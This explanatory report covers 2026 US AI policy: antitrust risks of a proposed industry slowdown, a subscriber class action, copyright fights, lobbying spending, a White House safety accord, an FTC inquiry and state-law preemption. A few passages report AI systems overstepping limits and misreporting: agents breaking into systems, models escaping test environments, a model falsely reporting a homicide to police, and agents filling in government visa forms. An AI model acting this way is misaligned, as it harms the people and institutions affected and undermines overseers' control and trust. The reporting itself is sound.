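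There is a precedent from 1969, when the Justice Department sued American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution-control technology. The carmakers settled by promising to stop. Good intentions may not help AI companies much in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court left it to Congress, not the engineers, to decide whether competition was too dangerous in a particular industry.

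Sharing safety information carries less risk. If OpenAI warns Anthropic how models can escape a test environment, both companies' products become safer and the companies can still compete. But engineers who discuss a dangerous ability may also reveal what their next model can do and when it will be ready. Rivals could use that information to coordinate their releases without signing an agreement.

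The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already offers protection that Holland & Knight considers only partial. It requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research before finding it illegal. For ventures that notify the government, it also limits damages to actual losses rather than triple that amount. A joint research project on controlling AI agents fits the act much better than a promise to do less research.

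### Amodei's waiver and Altman's refusal to wait

Anthropic had raised the idea of a coordinated pause by June 2026, and that month *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent it. On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026).

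Altman endorsed a version of Amodei's plan the same day. Two days later he said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The day after that, Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, and said the talks did not need a waiver.

Amodei and Lehane can both be right about the law because they were discussing different activities. Amodei wanted permission to discuss the pace of development, while the existing talks seemed to be about safety cooperation rather than a general slowdown. The companies' leaders differ more on the government's role. Amodei wants government mediation and regulation that covers every frontier developer in the country. Altman told employees the industry would have to create a standards body without relying on the US government to lead it, according to Business Today's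 *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

OpenAI lobbied for antitrust protection in the same quarter that Lehane called a waiver unnecessary. The two positions can be consistent, because a company may be confident of winning a lawsuit and still want a law that prevents the suit.

Congress was already considering such a law. Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Adam Schiff proposed an exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Bloomberg reported in September that lawmakers had added it to the defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable. The exemption closely matches what OpenAI reported lobbying on. As described, it would not cover an agreement to slow down.

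### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four consumers filed a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, harming paying subscribers. The plaintiffs want a jury trial, an injunction and triple damages, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

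The case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs present Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance. They also argue that the executives' request for a waiver shows they knew they needed legal protection.

Asking the government for a waiver is not itself an antitrust violation. Under a doctrine that the Supreme Court established in 1961, competitors may lobby together, even for rules that would hurt their rivals. The doctrine generally protects OpenAI and Anthropic's joint lobbying on model reviews, but not a private agreement they make while waiting for the government's answer.

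The plaintiffs' main difficulty will be proving an agreement. Several chief executives praised the same idea within hours, but companies can reach the same conclusion independently. Lehane's confirmation of private talks helps the plaintiffs more, although he described talks about safety. They will also have to show what subscribers lost, which is hard when the loss is a better model that might have existed. They do not allege that the companies' fears are fake, and they do not have to prove it.

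### Should AI companies get an exemption?

Critics on the left and right suspect that the largest companies want to protect themselves from competition. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the rules Amodei wants would burden new companies more than established ones. Some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have similar concerns, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

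These critics are right that an exemption could be abused, especially if it covered product plans and release dates. But a slowdown that applied only to the leading companies would give smaller ones time to catch up. The cartel argument is stronger against regulation that also restricts newcomers, or against an agreement that all the serious competitors join.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' answers on the subject in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, likewise thinks existing law gives AI companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

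The Justice Department can issue guidance telling companies that it does not intend to sue over a particular plan, but it cannot stop their customers from suing. Congress could do that by passing a law, but the Banks–Schiff exemption probably wouldn't have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit, because they complain about a slowdown rather than the sharing of safety information.

### Copyright and training data

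OpenAI made its copyright request earlier, in March 2025, when it asked the White House to loosen restrictions on training data so that American companies could compete with China, according to The Verge Today. AI developers copy huge numbers of books, articles and web pages to train their models, and OpenAI wants to do this without needing permission from every copyright holder.

Developers mostly rely on fair use, a legal defence that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. AI companies argue that their models learn patterns from books and produce something new. Authors and publishers reply that the companies copied whole books without paying for a licence and may use them to build competing products.

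The courts have not settled the question. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found fair use in cases against AI companies, but one judge said such copying will often be illegal, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). In one of the cases, authors accused Anthropic of downloading and keeping millions of pirated books, as Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC* describes. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion.

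In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so the decision does not directly settle the cases against OpenAI. Combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November. In another suit, filed in December 2025, the journalist John Carreyrou and other writers accuse OpenAI and five other companies of using pirated books, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025).

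Congress could override the courts in either direction. The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would let people sue in federal court over unauthorised use of their data, and Legis1 considers it a threat to AI companies' current business models. The White House can support OpenAI's position, but it cannot change copyright law on its own. That seems to be why the copyright page of the OpenAI lobbyists' report at the end of 2025 listed contact with only the House and Senate, while the pages on AI in general also listed the White House. Google and IBM also lobby on copyright.

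OpenAI's argument about China is plausible but easy to exaggerate. Chinese developers may gain an advantage if they can use works that American companies must license. But leading American companies can afford to pay for at least some of their data. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was less than a tenth of its revenue for the third quarter of 2026. That settlement covered only pirated books, however, and licensing everything OpenAI copies from the web could cost far more.

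## Meta, Apple and the wider field of technology lobbying

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, far more than Nvidia, Anthropic or OpenAI but low by its own standards. It had spent $7.1 million in the first quarter, according to Axios, and $5.99 million in the second. In the first quarter of 2025 it spent $8 million (Axios, 2025). Its total for 2025 was $26.29 million, more than any other company, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $11 million that year.

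Apple spent a record $3.1 million in the third quarter, more than any of the three AI companies, and lobbied on intellectual property, tariffs, children's online safety, competition and American chip manufacturing, according to UA.News. Issues other than AI therefore also contributed to the record spending. Apple's previous record year was 2025, when it spent $10 million, 27.9 per cent more than in 2024, according to Senate records reviewed by the Apple news site 9to5Mac. The site also wrote that Apple's spending rose in every quarter of 2025, but figures on the German blog Apfelpatient show that it fell from $2.45 million in the first quarter to $2.29 million in the second.

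| In-house reports, $ million | Third quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | Change over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.8 | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 | 2% |
| Amazon | 4.35 | 4.38 | – | – | – |
| Google | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.6 | – | – |
| Apple | 2.53 | – | – | 3.1 | 23% |
| Microsoft | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | – | – |
| Nvidia | 1.90 | 1.29 | 1.25 | 2.15 | 13% |
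| Anthropic | 1.01 | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.11 | 109% |
| OpenAI | 0.92 | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.53 | 66% |

The 2025 amounts for Meta, Google and Microsoft come from Axios, and Amazon's from Quiver Quantitative. The latest firm figures for Amazon, Google and Microsoft are from the first half of 2026. According to UA.News, Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021, and Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter. The Financial Times reported in July that Google and Microsoft had just spent more than in any quarter since 2020.

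Most of the recent growth comes from the AI companies. Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* counts $41 million of lobbying by 11 technology companies and their main trade associations in the first half of 2026, about $3 million more than a year earlier. Spending by Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI rose from roughly $4 million to $8.3 million over the same period, so the rest of the group must have spent about $1 million less than the year before. Meta's decline accounts for most of that drop. Issue One's list leaves out Amazon and Apple, which together spend around $7 million a quarter.

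Total spending also exaggerates the older companies' lead on AI policy, because they lobby on many other subjects. Amazon's report for the third quarter of 2025 covers satellite communications, work visas, counterfeits and music licensing. Its report for early 2026 adds drones and air cargo, according to Quiver Quantitative. Meta's first-quarter report includes data breaches, online fraud and a federal rule on payment apps alongside AI. Meta may still spend more on AI policy than Anthropic, but neither company has to report its spending by subject.

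Much of Meta's work in Washington would not appear in these totals. Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together* describes how Dina Powell McCormick, a Meta executive who was Trump's deputy national security adviser in his first term, spent a year courting officials. Meta announced a gift of smart glasses to blind veterans on the weekend of Trump's birthday in June. Soon after Democrats won the midterms, it brought two Democrats, Senator Raphael Warnock and Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, to watch veterans use them. It has also hired prominent Democratic operatives, and some employees worry that the company has leaned too far towards Trump.

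### Children's safety and age checks

Meta and Apple want opposite things on children's online safety, where two bills matter most. The Kids Online Safety Act would make social media companies and other online platforms do more to protect minors from harm, and it has AI provisions that interest Anthropic. The App Store Accountability Act would make app stores verify users' ages, get a parent's permission before a child downloads an app, and tell the app's developer the user's age group. Apple and Google run the two main app stores for phones.

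Meta listed both bills in its report for the first quarter of 2026, according to Quiver Quantitative. An outside lobbyist's *Lobbying Report* from October 2025 also lists both. It was evidently for Apple, since it mentions providing information about "Apple product features". As is usual for such filings, neither shows whether the company supported or opposed the bills.

Meta publicly supports having app stores check users' ages. A parent would then prove a child's age once, when setting up a phone, instead of separately for Instagram, Snapchat and every other app. This would also suit Meta commercially, because Apple and Google would have to collect the proof of age, protect it from hackers and deal with angry customers who failed the check. Meta could also blame the app store if a 12-year-old got onto Instagram with an adult's account.

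Apple objects that a store-wide age check would force it to collect sensitive information from everyone, including adults who only want a weather app. It thinks companies with risky apps should be responsible for keeping children off those apps. This position is also convenient for Apple, because Meta would then have to pay for checking Instagram users' ages and take the blame for mistakes.

Both have a reasonable point. A single check by the app store is easier for families, and fewer companies would handle identity documents. But a store can't check someone who opens Instagram in a web browser, and it doesn't see what children do inside an app. Store checks would therefore not remove the need for safety rules on platforms. They could also increase Meta's obligations, because a company that has received a user's age group can no longer claim it didn't know the user was a child.

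Google owns both an app store and YouTube, so it would face new duties whichever side won. It lobbied on at least a dozen federal bills about AI and children's safety in the last quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026).

The October report also lists the Open App Markets Act and the App Store Freedom Act, which would weaken Apple's control over how people get apps on an iPhone. If Congress passed one of those bills together with the age-check bill, rival stores would also need to verify ages. Apple could use that requirement to argue against opening the iPhone to rival stores, or against the age checks.

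Neither children's safety bill had become law when the companies lobbied on them in the third quarter. The Senate passed an earlier version of the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it. Members have since introduced new versions in both chambers (S. 1748 and H.R. 6484), and the App Store Accountability Act also has a version in each (S. 1586 and H.R. 3149). Both bills will lapse in January unless they pass before then.

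Meta may be trying to change the Kids Online Safety Act as well as shift the burden of checking ages to app stores. Issue One alleges that the company sought wording in the Senate negotiations that would give it legal immunity. Immunity could be worth far more than the cost of checking ages, because Meta faces lawsuits over harm to young users. On its political engagement page, Meta lists "platform integrity including youth safety" among the issues it lobbies on, but doesn't say what outcome it wants.

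### How many people lobby on AI

Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026. In the first quarter there were 307, including 88 for Alphabet and 86 for Meta, according to Fortune (2026). The count includes in-house lobbyists and those at outside firms. Thirty of the 324 worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six companies.

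Issue One puts the total at one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, though with 535 members the ratio is closer to one for every 1.65. Both ratios make the companies' presence look more uniform than it is, because a lobbyist who works for Meta all year counts the same as one who handles a single issue for it alongside a dozen other clients.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, published a broader count in *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026). The group searched the House's lobbying records from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centres or related terms, then compared the number of lobbyists on the matching reports with OpenSecrets' count of all federal lobbyists.

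| Year | Lobbyists who reported work on AI | All federal lobbyists | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,332 | 12,663 | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 12,913 | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 13,028 | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 13,699 | 26% |

About a quarter of federal lobbyists worked on AI at least once in 2025. This does not mean that AI took up a quarter of all lobbying, because a hospital lobbyist who spent the year on Medicare payments would count if one quarterly report also mentioned AI in diagnosis. Growth in the number of AI lobbyists slowed from 66 per cent in 2023 to 40 per cent in 2024 and 15 per cent in 2025.

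Some of the increase probably reflects a change in how lobbyists describe their work. Keenan Austin Reed, who runs the lobbying firm Alpine Group, told Bloomberg Government that "every client has AI embedded now." A software company that lobbied on "data analytics" in 2021 might well call the same product AI today. The search can also miss relevant work because, as Tanglis and O'Grady point out, a company lobbying for data centres may write only "energy infrastructure" on its report.

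Many lobbyists have several clients, so Public Citizen also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client that reported work on AI. These pairings rose 265 per cent, from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025. They are a better measure of growth in demand than the number of lobbyists, which stays the same when an AI lobbyist takes on more AI clients. However, they give little indication of hours worked or money spent.

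The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business group, had the most lobbyists reporting AI work in 2025, with 91. Microsoft had 63, Meta 55, Amazon 48, Google 45 and Nvidia 28. Nearly all of Nvidia's 31 lobbyists that year worked on AI. Issue One counted 87 Meta lobbyists in the first nine months of the year, which suggests that about a third of them never reported AI work.

### What lobbying firms earn from AI

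Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million in 2025 from clients who hired them to lobby on AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. They earned $37.2 million of that in the fourth quarter, a record at the time and 38 per cent more than a year earlier. Since 2019 they have earned almost $420 million from this work.

Bloomberg Government searched the reports of outside firms for a long list of terms and added up the income on every report that contained any of them. The list includes "machine learning" and "chatbot", but also "robotics", "internet of things" and "smart glasses". A report's whole amount counts, because firms don't have to divide their income by subject. If a hospital group paid a firm $60,000 to lobby on drug prices, nursing shortages and AI, the full $60,000 would go into the total.

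That means the figure overstates lobbying on AI by outside firms. It probably understates AI lobbying as a whole, because it excludes in-house costs, which make up most of the spending at Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. It also omits advice that doesn't legally count as lobbying. For example, Forbes Tate helps TurbineOne, a defence AI company, with its messaging on AI but is not registered to lobby for it, so the fees are not disclosed.

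Oprysko reported more than $53 million in AI-related lobbying revenue for the first quarter of 2026, 36 per cent more than a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is inconsistent with Bloomberg Government's earlier count. The earlier count was almost $92 million for the first three quarters of 2025, an average of about $31 million each, and a record $37.2 million for the fourth. Bloomberg Government probably widened its search between the two counts, so the jump from $37.2 million to $53 million is unreliable. The yearly growth rates of 38 and 36 per cent are close to each other and likely to be more reliable.

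In the third quarter, some Washington lobbying firms had record revenue while others earned less than before, according to Law360's *Firms See Mixed Q3 Lobbying Results Ahead Of Midterms*. Those results cover lobbying on all subjects, so revenue from AI lobbying may have kept growing even at firms whose total fell.

### Newcomers and trade groups

More than 100 companies and other organisations hired lobbyists on AI for the first time in the first quarter of 2026, Oprysko reported. Many had goals other than passing or stopping a bill, with some seeking introductions to procurement officials so they could sell AI tools to federal agencies and others only wanting to know what new rules might be coming.

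Coretsu, a start-up that makes AI tools for government, paid five lobbying firms $610,000 in the quarter, more than Anthropic or OpenAI paid outside firms. Most newcomers spent much less. Lucid Bots, a drone maker, paid $30,000, and Character AI, whose users create and chat with AI characters, paid $40,000.

AI-focused defence start-ups are also spending more on lobbying. Together, dozens of them spent over $10 million in the first nine months of 2026, up more than 60 per cent in a year, according to OpenSecrets figures in Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent*. Spending by older contractors such as Lockheed Martin hardly changed. The start-ups' combined total was only a little over half of what Meta spent in the same period.

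Investors lobby too. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid outside lobbyists $1 million in 2025, more than three times as much as in 2024. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen advises Trump, so the firm has access to the White House without those lobbyists.

Trade groups let companies lobby on shared interests without making their own names prominent. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, lobbied the White House and federal agencies on data centres in 2025. That November, a second group, the AI Infrastructure Coalition, brought together Meta, Microsoft and Google with ExxonMobil, the power company Duke Energy and Andreessen Horowitz. Its leaders are former senator Kyrsten Sinema and former Republican congressman Garret Graves. The coalition had not appeared in any lobbying report when Public Citizen published its study in early 2026.

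The number of lobbyists who reported work on data centres grew from 68 in 2022 to more than 400 in 2025. "It is hand-to-hand combat on actually getting these projects up and running," Alex Vogel, whose firm represents Nvidia, told Bloomberg Government.

Tanglis and O'Grady note that some attempts to influence policy won't show up in lobbying data. One example involves PJM Interconnection, which runs the wholesale electricity market in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM's members and other interested parties help write its rules, which can determine how soon a data centre gets power and who pays for it. A consulting firm owned by Rich Glick represents the Data Center Coalition in discussions about those rules. Glick used to chair the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees PJM.

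### Civil-society and AI-safety groups

Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 per cent of the lobbyist-client pairings that Public Citizen counted for 2025. The other 18 per cent, or 1,094 pairings, involved unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients. Groups that campaign for AI safety rules must make up an even smaller share, because the 18 per cent also includes clients such as universities, which may hire lobbyists mainly to win research money.

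Tanglis fears that this imbalance will leave companies and their lobbyists to decide "when to alert authorities about problems" (quoted in Sludge, 2026). His report argues that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. The lobbyist counts don't establish that, since they show only how many people lobbied and for whom.

Some corporate lobbyists oppose lighter rules for AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record labels, paid outside lobbyists over $1 million in 2025 and wants to stop AI developers from weakening copyright. ASCAP, which represents songwriters and music publishers, paid outside lobbyists more than Apple or Anthropic did. OpenAI therefore faces opponents with comparable money on copyright, but no industry of similar size depends for its profits on stricter rules for testing dangerous models or preventing loss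 of control.

Safety groups depend on donors, and their tax status can limit how much they spend on lobbying. A charity that chooses the tax code's fixed spending test may spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, however large its budget, and Anthropic spent twice that in a single quarter. Charities often set up a separate advocacy organisation that can lobby without this cap, but donations to it are not tax-deductible, which makes the money harder to raise.

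Lobbying reports are a poor measure of these groups' total budgets because they leave out most research, public education and media work. Small groups may not meet the thresholds for registering, so a safety group with three employees who each visit Congress occasionally could be active all year and not appear in Public Citizen's count.

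## Why the spending rose and where the companies disagree

Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI all spent record amounts on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, but their spending grew at different times. Nvidia accounts for about two-thirds of the combined increase since the second quarter, while Anthropic and OpenAI account for almost nine-tenths of the increase over a year.

| In-house reports | Change since second quarter of 2026 | Change since third quarter of 2025 |
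|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | +$900,000 | +$250,000 |
| Anthropic | +$140,000 | +$1,100,000 |
| OpenAI | +$330,000 | +$610,000 |
| Together | +$1,370,000 | +$1,960,000 |

Nvidia's lobbying spending rose suddenly in the summer, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's had been climbing for longer, so the reasons for Nvidia's increase may not explain theirs.

### Testing the explanations against the dates

The federal government now makes decisions about individual AI companies, which gives them a reason to lobby even when no bill is advancing in Congress. Nvidia depends on export licences, and in June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Six days later, a bipartisan group of House members asked the administration whether rival companies should expect similar treatment (Duncan, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*, 2026). Personal relations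 seem to have played a part in the withdrawal. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic had at first dismissed the problem, while a source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve it (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026). If such disputes depend partly on who is negotiating, it makes sense to hire lobbyists whom officials already know and trust.

This explanation fits the growth in Anthropic's spending in the first half of the year better than the small increase in the third quarter. But companies were still discussing federal rules with the White House that summer. Officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

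Pending bills best explain Nvidia's increase, since its spending peaked in both years during the fight over the defence bill. The increase may also include some spending on state lobbying or public campaigns, which Method C counts.

The number of AI bills explains little by itself, because the 99 that the Project On Government Oversight cites, about half of them aimed at reducing harms, date from the whole of the current Congress, which began in January 2025. The more important factor is when a bill has a realistic chance of passing and its sponsors are still open to changes. For OpenAI, that time may have come in the summer. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft AI law on 4 June, then moved its safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. OpenAI reported lobbying on safety oversight that quarter. In September, Obernolte still hoped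 for a committee hearing in November and a House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The midterm elections explain the timing less well. Nvidia spent almost as much in the third quarter of 2025, when there was no national election, and Meta's spending fell slightly in the quarter before the vote. Companies that want to influence elections can also give to super PACs instead of lobbying. The election result may affect lobbying more than the campaign did. Democrats won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia then looked for Democratic lobbyists before Jensen Huang's December testimony, and any spending on them will appear in its fourth-quarter report.

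Nvidia, a public company since 1999, had by far the largest increase in lobbying spending in the third quarter. Anthropic's spending rose by only 7 per cent, even though a planned stock-market listing makes a dispute with the government riskier, because the dispute can frighten investors. Anthropic went public on 19 November, the Associated Press reported, so it was preparing its listing during the third quarter.

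Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action thinks the companies are spending more because Americans are demanding accountability and regulation. Two polls show public concern about AI, but neither shows that trust fell during the quarter. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is 'Morally Binding', Urges Tech Giants To 'Self-Police'* cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September in which 73 per cent were concerned that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites another in which 80 per cent considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Spending had also risen before the summer's break-ins by AI agents. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic and OpenAI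 had reached new spending highs by the first quarter. Public opinion probably affects lobbying mainly by making strict laws more likely.

Much of the long rise in OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending comes from the ordinary growth of their lobbying offices. OpenAI has filed in-house lobbying reports only since late 2023 and Anthropic since 2024, and both still spend less than Google or Microsoft. New lobbyists' salaries recur every quarter, so an office that keeps hiring will keep setting spending records even in a quiet summer. This doesn't explain the increase at Nvidia, where spending fell for three quarters before it jumped. Nvidia hired a new head of government relations in June, but one hire is unlikely to account for much of a $900,000 increase.

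The defence bill most likely drove Nvidia's jump in spending, while Anthropic and OpenAI probably spent more because they were still building up their Washington offices. They had good reason to expand, since both the administration and Congress were considering rules for their models.

### The White House accord of 29 September

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence the day before the quarter ended. Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). On a single page, the companies promised four layers of checks:

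- internal controls that monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team to make sure that the controls work and to fix any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls;
- an independent committee of the company's board to oversee the work and receive reports from the team and the auditor.

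Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company that breaks its promises risks bad publicity and political pressure, not a legal penalty. The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore both pass their audits after very different tests.

The draft law that Obernolte and Trahan published in June was much tougher. It would have required the largest developers to have a licensed outside body audit them every six months, and it would have set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The accord says only that "over time, it may make sense" to turn its steps into law.

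Some of the signatories were already taking these steps in some form, so the accord is easier to keep but may change little. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Amodei said after the meeting that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion. Earlier that day, Trump had promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI.

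Musk called the arrangement "grading each other's homework", which he considered better than companies assessing only their own work, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). His description fits poorly because the accord relies on outside auditors, though the companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) that those meetings could raise antitrust concerns, because subscribers were already suing over an alleged agreement to slow AI development.

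On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force of four senior officials to coordinate federal AI policy. They have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, nothing published by early October gave them a role in enforcing the accord.

The force met representatives of the signatories on 3 December and agreed on a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the internal controls. By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a first board committee review.

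The companies signed the accord too late for it to explain much of the third quarter's spending. Negotiating it may have added to that spending, but chief executives can meet the president without adding much to the lobbying costs their companies report.

### The Federal Trade Commission inquiry

The day after the accord, news broke that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). The inquiry also covers METR, an independent research group that Anthropic and OpenAI used to analyse safety incidents.

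On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which compel a company to provide evidence before any lawsuit. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The FTC can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, so it may compare what the companies told customers about safety with their own records.

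On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi wrote in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency's focus on the company appeared to confirm this. The evidence for that is thin, because OpenAI had received a similar demand for documents on the same day as Anthropic, and an FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had also received demands to testify. Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

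The inquiry followed several incidents, some involving government systems. One of Anthropic's models falsely reported a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company's agents tried to fill in visa forms on the State Department's website, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force responded by ordering all AI companies to report security incidents immediately.

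The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who also helps lead that force, doubts that the systems were acting on their own. He said reviews of their logs showed them following instructions. If he is right, companies will find it harder to avoid blame by describing their models as rogue. Ferguson, whose agency is investigating AI companies' safety, also accused the companies of trying to panic Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" that would keep smaller competitors from catching up.

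As of 4 November, the FTC had not announced legal action against either company, and an inquiry is not an accusation that they broke the law. OpenAI promised to cooperate.

The demands came after the third quarter, so they can't have raised spending in that quarter, although the companies may have learned of the inquiry earlier. The demands may not raise reported fourth-quarter spending much either, because answers the government compels don't count as lobbying.

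### Federal preemption of state AI laws

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can make a federal rule a ceiling, which stops states from going further, or a floor, which leaves stricter state laws in force. Much of the industry wants a ceiling because the states have been far more active than Congress. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. The group estimates that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. But that estimate depends on the group's assumptions about adoption and productivity, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out.

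Trump's allies first tried to add a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to his 2025 tax and spending bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to override state AI laws through the defence bill for 2026 also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. A president can't repeal a state law, but he can have his officials challenge it in court and try to withhold federal money. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force for such lawsuits and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States with such laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund.

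The Justice Department set up the task force in January, but the Commerce Department's review had stalled by spring, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, replied that the FTC lacks authority to override state law. By then Colorado had replaced its act with a weaker one, before any court ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A lawsuit may therefore influence state policy even if its legal argument is weak.

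In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a set of principles, arguing that states should not regulate the development of AI. States could keep general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, and could still decide where data centres go, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models, in return for federal audits and safety plans. The narrower FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. It would bar states from imposing new requirements on them for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

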